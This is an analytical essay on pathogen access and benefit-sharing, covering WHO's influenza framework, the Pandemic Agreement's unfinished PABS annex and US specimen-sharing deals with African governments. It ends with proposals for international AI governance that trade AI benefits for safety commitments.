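A country that withholds virus samples can also harm public health and still gain nothing. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes how Brazil's access laws held up samples during the Zika outbreak of 2016. The virus then reached Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could collect it themselves, so Brazil lost its leverage.

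Whether Indonesia was justified depends largely on whether it could have won changes by safer means. The later negotiations suggest that it would have struggled, since rich countries resisted binding commitments even under the threat of further refusals. H5N1 did not become a pandemic during the standoff, but Indonesia could not have been sure it wouldn't, so its refusal was still risky.

### The bargain of 2011

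The talks took four years. Shashikant (2011), writing for Third World Network in *"Milestone" virus/benefit-sharing agreement with shortcomings*, recounts that developed countries opposed contracts binding their companies and tried several times to end the talks, particularly after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. They eventually accepted a binding contract in exchange for weaker terms on patents and know-how. On 24 May 2011 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (the influenza framework).

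WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011) covers only flu viruses with pandemic potential, not seasonal flu or other diseases. Under it, countries "should" send such viruses to WHO's laboratories promptly, "as feasible", so a government can refuse without breaking a firm obligation. A government that sends a virus consents to its onward transfer under two standard contracts.

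One contract governs transfers between laboratories inside the network. Laboratories accept it automatically when they take on their WHO roles. Recipients must seek to involve scientists from the country that supplied the virus and must credit their work. They also "should" not seek patents on the virus. These terms address several of Indonesia's original complaints. WHO also records transfers in a public online system so that countries can see where their samples went.

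The other contract applies to anyone outside the network who receives a virus, such as a vaccine company or university. The recipient signs with WHO rather than the country that supplied the sample. WHO distributes the benefits according to health risk and need, so nobody has to prove which country's virus led to which vaccine, and a country that never supplied a sample can still receive doses. This partly answers Hampton's objection, although the bargain still depends on somebody having viruses that companies want. Unresolved disputes under this contract go to binding arbitration.

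Companies choose their commitments from a menu. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must pick at least two of these six:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
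- grant such licences free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO

The 10% figures are negotiable within a range of 5 to 20%. Companies that make other products, such as test kits, choose one commitment from a similar list, and universities only have to consider contributing.

Separately from these contracts, manufacturers that use the network jointly pay WHO half of the network's running costs each year. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, which put the companies' share at about $28 million. WHO divides this sum among them according to their nature and capacity. The sum is known in advance and does not depend on sales of pandemic vaccine.

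### What companies have paid and promised

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that by 2026 companies had paid 350 million dollars in these yearly contributions and WHO had signed more than 100 contracts. Payments began in 2012, so companies paid an average of roughly 25 million dollars a year, a little under half the network's cost in 2010. By then, companies had paid almost nothing into the voluntary Cali Fund.

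The number of contracts is less impressive than it looks. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* breaks down an earlier total of 93:

| Who signed | What they must commit to | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs | At least two options from the menu | 15 |
| Makers of other products, such as test kits | One option | 2 |
| Universities and research institutions | Nothing compulsory, though 29 offered something | 76 |

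Most of the promised vaccine must therefore come from no more than 15 contracts. Together they secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, by WHO's count. WHO has also secured up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Knowledge Ecology International's *Article 10 of zero draft Benefit Sharing Opens Source Dividend* (2023) found that a typical vaccine contract in early 2023 gave WHO 8% of a company's doses and reserved another 2% for it to buy at affordable prices. None of the vaccine makers had chosen to license its technology. Shashikant had warned of this in 2011, arguing that licences should be compulsory and that 10% was far too little for developing countries, which held about 80% of the world's population. The arithmetic supports her on quantity. If companies made a billion doses in the first months of a pandemic, 11% would be 110 million,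 enough to give one dose to fewer than 2% of the people in those countries.

The money has paid for work in 86 countries, including better laboratories, surveillance, vaccine regulation and pandemic planning. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) calls the framework the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health. She runs it and is likely to see it favorably, but its payment record is stronger than any under the biodiversity or seed treaties, which supports her claim. She also concedes that the funds are limited and only supplement other sources.

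### Why companies paid

The second contract is binding, but it does not fully explain why companies paid the 350 million dollars, because its standard text has no clause on the yearly contribution. The contribution comes from the 2011 resolution, in which governments wrote that manufacturers using the network "will make" the payment. World Health Assembly resolutions do not have the force of international law, so companies must have had other reasons to pay.

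The most likely reason is that flu vaccine makers rely on the network every year for updated seasonal strains and for the reference materials used to measure a vaccine's strength. A firm that refused to pay would damage its relations with a supplier it could hardly replace. The payment also helps maintain a service that the firm itself uses.

The small number of firms also matters, because each large manufacturer can find out whether its rivals are paying their share, and WHO can approach a defaulter directly. But thousands of companies in half a dozen industries could owe money to the Cali Fund, and nobody has a list of them.

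Finally, a flu virus is a physical thing that moves from a known laboratory to a known recipient, and the supplying countries consent to the transfer only if the recipient signs an agreement. Access is slightly less strict in practice. WHO sends each shipment with a notice that the recipient must sign, which suggests that a virus can arrive before the signature. A government may also give a virus directly to a company, as Indonesia planned to do with Baxter, as long as WHO's laboratories get the same material with priority.

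WHO's leverage over companies depends on their need for viruses. IFPMA, the drug makers' global federation, objected that its members had to sign contracts to get pandemic flu viruses, while signing was voluntary for makers of generic antiviral drugs. A company copying an existing drug has little use for a new virus sample, so WHO can't press it to sign by withholding one.

These explanations all fit the facts, but the framework is a single case in which they operate together, so we can't tell from the payments how much each contributes. Governments are also major buyers of flu vaccine, which gives companies another reason to stay on good terms with them.

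### The gap for sequence data

In 2011 negotiators disagreed about whether the contracts should cover a virus's genetic parts, which the United States and others wanted to leave out. The compromise covers RNA extracted from a virus and DNA copies of one or more complete viral genes, but not sequence data. Governments asked laboratories to share that data quickly with each other and with the country of origin. They noted that sequence data was moving towards open databases and that some countries considered its publication sensitive, and asked WHO's Director-General to consult the framework's advisory group on how to resolve this.

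They have not resolved it in the framework's text. A second edition, WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), includes one amendment to the contract for outside recipients, which the Assembly adopted in 2019. It extends the duty to sign to some companies that have another organisation handle the viruses for them. This closes a loophole for physical viruses but does not change the rules for sequences.

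A company can therefore design a vaccine from a published H5N1 sequence, as companies did with the virus that causes COVID-19, without receiving a sample or promising any doses. This would have been difficult in 2007, so Indonesia could publish its sequences and still have leverage by withholding its viruses. Publishing the sequences today would give away much more.

Firms' use of sequences in place of virus samples threatens the yearly contribution less than the vaccine commitments. The total contribution depends on the network's running costs, and WHO can bill any manufacturer that uses the network, including one that never asks for a pandemic virus. A firm that worked only from sequences and made no seasonal vaccine might avoid both obligations. The problem could grow as vaccine makers rely less on growing live virus, though established firms still need the network for seasonal vaccines.

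Governments are now trying to settle the question for other pathogens in a separate negotiation. Delegates were open to requiring users to sign an agreement before accessing the data, according to Health Policy Watch's *PABS IGWG7 Debriefing of Informals* (2026).

### Vaccine promises that no pandemic has tested

No flu pandemic has occurred since 2009, so WHO has never called on the vaccine commitments. The yearly payments show that companies will pay modest, predictable amounts in ordinary times. Handing over a tenth of their vaccine production while their own governments are demanding every dose would be much harder.

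In 2009 WHO received donated vaccine largely after paying countries had placed their orders. The contracts should prevent a repeat by giving WHO its share as production proceeds. But a government could ban exports from a factory on its territory, and WHO's contract binds only the company. Arbitration would be a weak remedy because the worst of a pandemic might be over before a ruling.

It could also be unclear when the commitments begin. More than ten years after the 2009 pandemic, IFPMA complained that WHO had still not defined how to declare an influenza pandemic. WHO reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years, which should catch outdated terms, but a review cannot show how a company will behave under pressure from its home government.

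Some governments are also arranging vaccine supplies beyond WHO's share. In May 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) announced an agreement with CSL Seqirus to reserve pandemic flu vaccine for Latin America and the Caribbean, with part of the production in Argentina. CSL Seqirus is the vaccine business of CSL, the company whose plans had angered Indonesia twenty years earlier.

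## The pandemic agreement and its unfinished annex on pathogens

The 2011 influenza framework covers only flu, so when COVID-19 arrived no contract obliged vaccine makers to set doses aside for WHO. On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which extends the influenza bargain to other diseases. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers would reserve part of their production for WHO to distribute. Eighteen months later no country could sign the agreement, because governments had not agreed on the terms of that exchange. The United States, which has left WHO, has been making its own agreements with African governments to obtain samples.

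### What manufacturers would owe

Under the bargain in Article 12 of the agreement that WHO (2025) adopted, members are to share samples and sequence data quickly and, "on an equal footing", to share the benefits quickly and fairly. Unlike the influenza framework, the agreement covers sequence data from the start.

In a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alert under WHO's rules, each participating manufacturer must give WHO access to a share of the vaccines, treatments and tests it makes for the disease, as they are produced. The target is 20% of its production, of which it must donate at least half and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the company's nature and capacity.

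Suppose a company makes 50 million vaccine doses a month. WHO should get about 10 million, including at least 5 million free. A smaller firm might negotiate to sell WHO fewer doses, but not to donate fewer. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need, as with flu.

These terms are stricter than those for flu, where companies choose commitments from a menu. But a footnote leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" for later, and how much vaccine WHO would receive depends on that definition. If the companies that signed made only a quarter of the world's vaccine, their 20% would give WHO about 5% of the world's supply.

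Article 12 also calls for yearly payments, benefits in lesser emergencies, and options for licensing technology to manufacturers in developing countries. It gives no amounts for any of these.

### Why the terms went into an annex

The original talks lasted three years. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, a bulletin from the Geneva Graduate Institute, reports that negotiators reached consensus on the outline of the pathogen system, including the fixed share of production, during an exhausting final stretch. However, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that the last dispute was over technology transfer. Negotiators left the pathogen system's definitions, contracts, legal status and day-to-day operation to an annex.

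Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired those talks, defends this kind of compromise in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). She argues that a less ambitious text is better than nothing, because governments can build on it later.

Postponing the annex might have forced countries to start handing over pathogens while they were still negotiating over vaccines. To prevent this, governments decided that the agreement would open for signature only after the World Health Assembly had adopted the annex, and that every part of the pathogen system must start at the same time.

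The amendment rules give another reason to finish the annex first. Once the agreement is in force, a new annex of this kind would bind only the members that accepted it, so a government with a large drug industry could have joined the agreement and then stayed out of the part that cost its companies money.

The drawback of this protection is that the annex delays everything else in the agreement, including a supply network and rules on research. Even after countries sign the agreement, 60 countries or regional organisations such as the EU must ratify it before it takes effect.

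A working group was supposed to deliver the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) to the Assembly in May 2026, but it could not agree. On 22 May the Assembly gave the group another year, as Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with progress on both access and benefits but no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators planned further rounds for January, February and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the deadline.

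### Two designs for controlling the data

According to *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (Patnaik, 2026), the main design dispute is over who controls information about pathogens. In July 2026 the Africa Group and the EU each proposed a model.

Suppose a hospital laboratory isolates an unknown virus and sequences it. Both models would attach a permanent identifier to the sample and to the sequence, so that others could see where they came from. Both would also place the laboratory in a WHO-coordinated network and require a binding agreement before it sent the sample to a specialist centre abroad.

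Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, the sample and the raw data would stay with the country or with a host it chose. Before getting access, a vaccine company would have to register with WHO, accept the host's terms for using the data and sign a separate benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The model is meant to restore the leverage that countries lose when they publish sequences.

The EU's "hybrid" model would use shared rules to connect the laboratories and databases that scientists already use. It would offer several kinds of access and give less control to the country that found the virus.

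### Contracts, registration and anonymous users

More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that when talks resumed in September 2026, nearly every regional group that spoke asked for such contracts. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, rejected voluntary contributions and goodwill as a substitute for them. Indonesia said there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

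Cullinan writes that the EU opposes these contracts, and that its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised a "transactional approach". The disagreement looks narrower in Buder's account, because the EU's own model includes legally binding contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to terms that would bind every user from the earliest stage of research, whatever the user's purpose. The governments also disagree on whether the annex should contain finished contracts or only minimum requirements, which WHO would use as the basis for negotiating with each manufacturer.

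If a company signs a contract before it sees the sequence, nobody has to prove years later that its vaccine came from that sequence. Signing only when a product is ready avoids burdening researchers whose work produces no product, but by then a company may deny having used the shared data. Tracing that use would be very hard, as the dispute over biodiversity databases showed.

Anonymous access makes the problem worse because WHO cannot hold an unidentified user to a contract, so the federated model would register everyone, including academics. Registration is inconvenient and could interfere with automated searches across many databases. But it need not involve payment, and under the Africa Group's proposal only manufacturers would sign the separate benefit contract. The EU's concern about university research therefore seems weaker against this model than against a single contract for all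 users. Its concern about small companies remains, since a start-up may discover a vaccine long before it can realistically promise a share of production.

Manufacturers would bear most of the cost but have no vote in these talks, and the EU and other industrialised countries make much of the case for limiting manufacturers' obligations. These governments argue that rigid rules could slow product development and drive companies and scientists to get pathogens elsewhere. Supporters of contracts reply that legal certainty helps manufacturers too. This is plausible, since a vaccine maker in a pandemic would rather work under known terms than bargain with each affected government.

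The scientific objection to tying benefit-sharing to pathogen access is that it impedes the free sharing of information among researchers, which useful countermeasures depend on. Love (2026) makes this argument in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, and also doubts that the link gives countries much leverage, because the same pathogen often has several sources and countries do not share it exclusively. Love proposes enforcing benefit-sharing when a government authorises or buys a product, regardless of which sample the manufacturer used.

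In November, Pakistan answered the point about other sources by arguing that a pathogen being available somewhere is not the same as lawful, timely and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Companies may value quick access to reliable samples, but Pakistan's argument is weaker once a good sequence is public.

Love's proposal would avoid the tracing problem, but it depends on the countries with the largest markets, whose governments have been reluctant to bind their companies. A small country that refused to authorise a vaccine would mostly hurt its own people. Even a large one would hesitate to block a vaccine during a pandemic, so the condition would have to bind companies well before one starts.

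### Benefits when an outbreak is not a pandemic

The 20% target covers only pandemic emergencies, which must threaten to spread widely across countries, overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption. Many dangerous outbreaks don't meet that definition. Patnaik notes that health authorities were responding to an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo while diplomats discussed the annex. A country in that situation could share valuable samples under Article 12 and have no claim to the 20% if the disease stayed regional.

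For lesser international emergencies, Article 12 requires the annex to include benefits but leaves their size open. The Africa Group's model would apply the 20% share, half donated and half sold at cost, during a public health emergency, whatever the product's origin, according to *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals*, a comparison by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. That matters because useful products can come from elsewhere. Public Citizen points out that a vaccine effective against mpox was developed for smallpox, a related disease, before the recent outbreaks.

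Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause smaller emergencies but would not commit to supplying health products during them, according to a delegate quoted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). This account comes from Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' position. If it is accurate, the developing countries' objection is hard to answer, because countries sharing pathogens would have to do so in every serious outbreak but would be guaranteed health products only in the rarest ones.

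The list of covered pathogens therefore also determines which pathogens can trigger payment. By September 2026, negotiators had largely agreed to combine a regularly updated list with criteria for judging new pathogens. They still disagreed over whether the definition should say "including" those pathogens or "comprised of" them. Many developing countries preferred "comprised of" because it would make the scope definite.

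Many countries, particularly developed ones, also wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a covered pathogen. The EU feared that a country might otherwise withhold a discovery because nobody was yet ill. Others wanted a risk assessment first, because some new viruses found in remote animal populations pose no immediate risk to people. Governments had not agreed whether sharing would be a legal duty, and some would accept one only if benefits began early in an outbreak.

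### Laboratories and databases outside the rules

Both models rely on databases that WHO would recognise if they met common standards. Negotiators have to decide which existing databases qualify and whether users may download raw data or only work with it where it is stored.

The three central public archives exchange records daily. One of them, GenBank, does not ask users to register, and the American government, which runs it, does not take part in the talks. Unless the recognised databases kept covered pathogens out of this exchange, which many scientists would resist, a company could avoid registration by using GenBank.

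Physical samples are easier to control than sequence data, because a laboratory can refuse to send a sample without an agreement. Governments asked WHO's staff for papers on the laboratory network and the databases, and planned a session with laboratories in October 2026. Until governments decide which institutions take part, a government cannot know who would hold its samples or whose rules would govern them.

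### The American agreements

In 2025 the United States began replacing much of its old health aid with bilateral agreements under which recipient governments gradually take over more of the cost. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports more than 30 memorandums worth 20 billion dollars. The article is from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in presenting American aid badly, though other outlets report many of the same terms.

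The health memorandums Human Rights Watch reviewed also committed governments to negotiate specimen-sharing agreements, according to JURIST's *US to exchange health aid for access to surveillance data*. Public Citizen lists eleven countries known to have signed such agreements: Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eswatini, Ethiopia, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda.

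The American template, the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), proposed a term of 25 years, although the accompanying aid ran only to 2030. Cameroon negotiated this down to ten years, renewable by agreement. The signed text, the U.S. State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), took effect on 15 January 2026. Its terms compare with Article 12 as follows:

| | Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement | US agreement with Cameroon |
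|---|---|---|
| Who gets samples and data | Users under rules that the annex must set | The US government, within five days of asking, and up to ten American organisations it chooses |
| What comes back | A target of 20% of production in a pandemic, at least half of it free | Priority "immediately behind" American domestic need, at the US price or less |
| Which products count | Any that participating manufacturers make for the pathogen | Those developed "primarily" from Cameroon's samples and data |
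| Who owes the benefit | Manufacturers, by contract with WHO | The US government, if funds are available |

Cameroon can therefore buy a product after the United States has met its own needs, but has no right to free doses. The word "primarily" may remove even that option, because developers often combine material from several countries. If Cameroon fails to share, the United States can reduce its aid to Cameroon. The two governments settle disagreements only by consulting each other.

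Some countries got better terms. Public Citizen compared seven signed agreements and found that Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda had won the right to know when the United States passes their samples to others. Those three also removed the limit of ten recipients, which allows wider distribution. Nigeria and Uganda also won credit in scientific publications.

Other governments refused. Kenya says it has no specimen agreement and will share data on request if its regulators approve and the data relates to American-supported work, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. Tanzania's health minister also said the country had not signed one. Ghana rejected its aid deal in April 2026, reportedly over access to its citizens' health records.

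Zimbabwe walked away in February from an agreement worth 367 million dollars over five years (figure from TRT Afrika, *Africa CDC raises major concerns over data, pathogen sharing*). Its spokesperson objected that Zimbabwe would supply raw materials for discovery without any assurance of getting the resulting products. In September the United States ended all health assistance to the country (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*, Associated Press).

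Zambia held out, and in October its health minister announced a revised deal with no obligation to share specimens or individual health data. Under it, the United States would provide 1.5 billion dollars over five years. You et al. report that Washington had earlier wanted Zambia to sign a critical minerals pact alongside the health deal. Zambia's minerals may have strengthened its bargaining position, but nobody has published enough about the talks to know.

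The American offer reasonably aims to spot epidemics early and start work on tests and treatments. It also provides money for clinics now, while the WHO system promises products at an uncertain date. A health minister who has to keep HIV treatment running could sensibly accept it. The objection is that the offer makes that treatment depend on sharing pathogens with a government that promises so little in return.

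### Whether the agreements weaken Africa's joint position

African countries have negotiated as a bloc with WHO's other members. Lia Tadesse Gebremedhin, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalls that some states sent 20 to 25 experts to the original talks, while an African country might send one or two. By combining their expertise, 47 countries were able to negotiate with a common voice. Under the American agreements, each country again negotiates alone, with its aid at stake. A critic quoted in *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power*, a report by the science news service SciDev.Net, says this weakens the continent's collective bargaining power.

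The damage can occur even if most of the bloc does not sign, because a company needs only one good source for a virus. The signatories include the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, which have both had repeated Ebola outbreaks. If either sends the US government a sample, the government can pass it to an American vaccine maker that has never signed anything with WHO. That company could then develop the product the world needs without owing WHO anything.

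The annex would not automatically undo this bilateral deal. Cameroon has promised that joining any multilateral system will not affect its duties to the United States, and the Pandemic Agreement does not change members' obligations under other international agreements.

Public Citizen suggests that African countries could respond together by always sharing through common databases instead of sending material directly. Cameroon's text leaves little room for that, because it allows publication in a public database "if requested by the U.S. Government", and only for sequence data. Publishing openly would also give up the control that the federated model is meant to preserve.

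The harm may be limited. The US agreements let countries share samples with others too, and manufacturers in Europe or Asia have no guarantee of getting the samples through Washington. More than 80% of the Africa Group and its partners reportedly back the federated model, so the bilateral deals have not visibly broken the bloc's position in Geneva. Supplier countries also already had little leverage wherever companies could work from published sequences.

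How much the agreements matter depends largely on what the annex requires of companies. If a company owes doses only when it obtains a virus through WHO's system, it can easily avoid owing them by using the American route. If members instead require every manufacturer that sells pandemic products in their markets to sign, it no longer matters where a company got the virus. African countries could therefore protect themselves better by demanding wide coverage of manufacturers than by trying to control every sample.

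### What eighteen months of waiting cost

Agreeing on the principle first gave developing countries a figure of 20% in an adopted text by May 2025, and the Africa Group still uses that figure in its model. If governments had insisted on settling the databases and contracts at the same time, they might have adopted nothing, especially with the United States withdrawing.

But the agreed principle did little to settle the remaining disputes. Governments can all endorse sharing "on an equal footing" and still disagree about whether a company must sign a contract before it downloads a sequence or after it has a vaccine. They also agreed on a percentage without agreeing on whose production it applied to. These choices affect who gets money and control, so postponing them left much of the bargaining unfinished.

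Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity had also agreed on a principle and postponed the terms, but companies kept free access to sequences while the Cali Fund stayed nearly empty. The pandemic negotiators tried to avoid this by delaying signature until both sides of the exchange were ready. That gives suppliers a veto over the treaty but not control over the viruses, because scientists can still publish sequences and governments can still send samples abroad during the delay.

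Delay therefore harms the supplying countries more than it appears to. If a pandemic began before the annex took effect, the agreement would not oblige any manufacturer to deliver doses. The 2025 resolution only urges governments to act voluntarily. Amprou also warns that when talks go on for a long time, the diplomats and health experts who were there from the start leave. Above all, the delay gave the United States time to offer individual governments a different bargain. If WHO's members adopt the annex in May 2027, Cameroon's agreement could still have more than eight years left.

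## Proposals to trade AI benefits for safety commitments

Under the AI safety proposals, the countries with the technology would offer to share its benefits, whereas in the pandemic talks the countries with samples are demanding a share. The proposals are still mostly drafts, so the case for them rests on argument and comparisons with fields such as aviation.

### What a leading country could share

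GovAI distinguishes three kinds of benefit: the resources that go into building AI, access to finished AI systems, and money.

The resources include compute, training data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. Governments could pay for a shared computing centre and give researchers in poorer countries time on it, as many countries share the particle accelerators at CERN. Each resource is much less useful without the others. For example, a university with free computing time will gain little if it has no engineers who can train a model.

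Access to finished systems requires less of the recipient. A rich government might subsidise a leading model so that clinics in Malawi could afford it, or an AI company might charge less in poor countries, as streaming services do. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender, has done a little of this, approving nearly 8 million dollars of finance for foreign purchases of American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023.

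Money is more flexible, because recipients can spend it on things that have nothing to do with AI. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever passed a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's economic output. The promise costs little while the windfall is only a possibility. That makes companies more willing to sign, but it also means nobody knows whether they would pay once they owed the money. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

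The form of a benefit also affects how easily a leader can withdraw it if the other side breaks the bargain's conditions. It can cut off cloud computing time as easily as online access to a model, but it would struggle to recover chips that had arrived in another country.

### Three motives that pull apart

GovAI also sorts the reasons for sharing into three groups. Some people want faster growth and better services in poor countries, and might fund a tool that advises farmers on crop diseases. Others want poor countries to control their own technology, and would rather train local engineers to build models in local languages. The third motive is political, as when a leading state might offer another government cheap AI in exchange for adopting its safety standards, or to keep that government from buying from a rival.

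Only the political motive requires conditions, and those conditions can undermine the other aims. If a country receives subsidised models on condition that it uses one American company's cloud and builds no competing model, its clinics may improve while it becomes more dependent on foreign technology.

The argument for attaching safety conditions to AI benefits starts with a collective action problem. Most countries would probably be safer if every country tested powerful AI systems before releasing them, but each government may be tempted to let its own companies skip the tests while other countries do them. Giving chips, models or money only to states that follow the rules would give governments a reason to require the tests.

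### Certifying countries, step by step

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe such an arrangement in unusual detail. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while national regulators would oversee companies. The proposal excludes military AI and focuses on the most capable general-purpose models.

Suppose a middle-income country has two AI companies that sell abroad and one large data centre that needs new chips every few years. To win certification, it would first have to write the agreed minimum standards into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, this means three kinds of licence:

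- a licence to develop or release any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for which they suggest 10^24 arithmetic operations
- a licence for any company that trains models above a set size, which it would keep only by showing good security and a record of compliance
- a licence for any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which would have to account for the chips it buys and refuse service to unlicensed AI companies

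They expect the thresholds to change, because better methods let developers build the same model with less computation.

The organisation's auditors would then check whether the country had passed these laws and could enforce them. They would not normally inspect the two companies, which would protect trade secrets. A government with leading AI companies would be unlikely to admit foreign inspectors who might take the companies' methods back to their own countries. A country too small or poor to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

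Once certified, the country could trade AI products freely with other members. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models. Certification would not guarantee the country access to chips, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons.

Suppose the data centre sells computing time to an unlicensed company and the regulator ignores it. If the auditors found out, the country could lose its certificate. Each member's own trade law would then bar the country's AI products, so the organisation would not need any power to punish. Under the stronger version of the plan, members must pass such laws to be certified themselves. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a treaty breaker, and each government hopes another will do it. Under this plan, a government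 would have to change its own law to spare the offender.

The Cali Fund lacks this feature, because its governments only invited one another to legislate.

Trager and colleagues took the idea from civil aviation, among other fields. When a country's safety oversight falls below the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, American regulators can bar its airlines from the United States. They also cite a study of international treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that trade penalties cause compliance, since governments may attach them mainly to treaties they already intend to enforce. Trade restrictions are also easier to enforce in aviation than in AI, because airlines have to land their planes in the countries they serve, while a company can sell software over the internet.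 Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to cope with this.

The penalty also affects countries unevenly. If the country's two companies earn 100 million dollars a year abroad, losing certification is expensive when 80 million of that comes from members, but the government may not care when only 5 million does. A country with no AI exports would lose nothing from the import ban, only access to chips and models, which it might be able to buy from a non-member. The scheme therefore needs most of the large markets and nearly all the important suppliers. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others could follow until only a weaker, optional version remained.

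Members would mostly be offering the country trade that it already has. Trager and colleagues also want the new organisation, or a separate one, to spread safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits. But the scheme penalises countries by closing markets to them, so a poor country might reasonably see it as a threat to take trade away, with a promise of benefits added later.

### One laboratory, or a treaty with protocols

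Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, ask states to give up much more. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Every signatory would make its cloud companies block training runs above a set size, and signatories would check one another's enforcement. States that refused to sign or broke the agreement would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and the machines that make them.

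In return, the consortium would share its results equitably among its members. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific discoveries, perhaps in medicine, from narrow systems that handle one kind of task. Discoveries are a good thing to promise because sharing them with one more country costs almost nothing. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members would also have to divide the profits from automating much of the economy.

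A poor country that could never have built such systems gives up little by signing and may gain a great deal. A country with a serious AI industry would give up more, since it would have to stop now and trust the consortium to divide gains that might not arrive for many years. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to this. They admit that open membership conflicts with tight security, and suggest that many states could join the ban while few took part in the most sensitive research.

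*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also combines limits on AI with shared gains, but proposes to build up to the limits in stages. Countries would pool resources so that each could benefit from advances without paying for a full national programme. The pooling would come before the binding commitments and verified limits, so states would see some benefit before they gave up much. The leading states would risk others benefiting from the pool and then refusing to move on to the later stages.

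*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviewed the draft agreements from 2023 to early 2025 and judged benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives, ahead of joint research. The treaty it proposes would require audits of large models and require governments to halt development when public safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. But the provisions it lists include no benefits for members. Drafters of AI treaties have generally spent far more effort on states' obligations than on their benefits.

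| | Certification | MAGIC consortium | Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state must do | License large models, AI companies and data centres | Ban large training runs outside the consortium | Audit large models and halt dangerous ones |
| Who checks | An international organisation audits the state | Signatories check one another | Public safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors |
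| What the state gets | Trade with members, and possibly chips | A share of discoveries and later profits | Lower risk, with no other benefit specified |
| What it loses on a breach | Access to members' markets and possibly chips | Chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment | No penalty specified |

The same review also describes a framework convention, a broad treaty to which governments later add specific duties through protocols. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this because one treaty could cover both safety and benefit sharing. The biodiversity treaty developed in a similar way, and it took 18 years to get from the 1992 principle to the Nagoya Protocol's rules. Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the planned protocols in the treaty, with dates for negotiating them. This would help, but negotiators missed the date set for the pandemic agreement's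 annex. Making the safety and benefit protocols take effect together would protect both sides better than a timetable.

### The American case for sharing

Most of these designs depend on the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies and strong influence over the chip supply chain. The American argument for sharing is more self-interested than the development case. By offering other governments cheap access to advanced models, the United States could persuade them to adopt safety rules and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. It could also win support for its restrictions on chip exports to China, which have little effect unless allied suppliers cooperate.

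Sharing might also slow a race. A country that is behind in AI may take risks to catch up because it fears having nothing if it loses. If it could count on a share of the winner's gains, it might be better off spending less on its own programme. GovAI warns that giving a country AI technology can instead speed up the race, because it narrows the gap, and a country that had given up on competing may decide it now has a chance.

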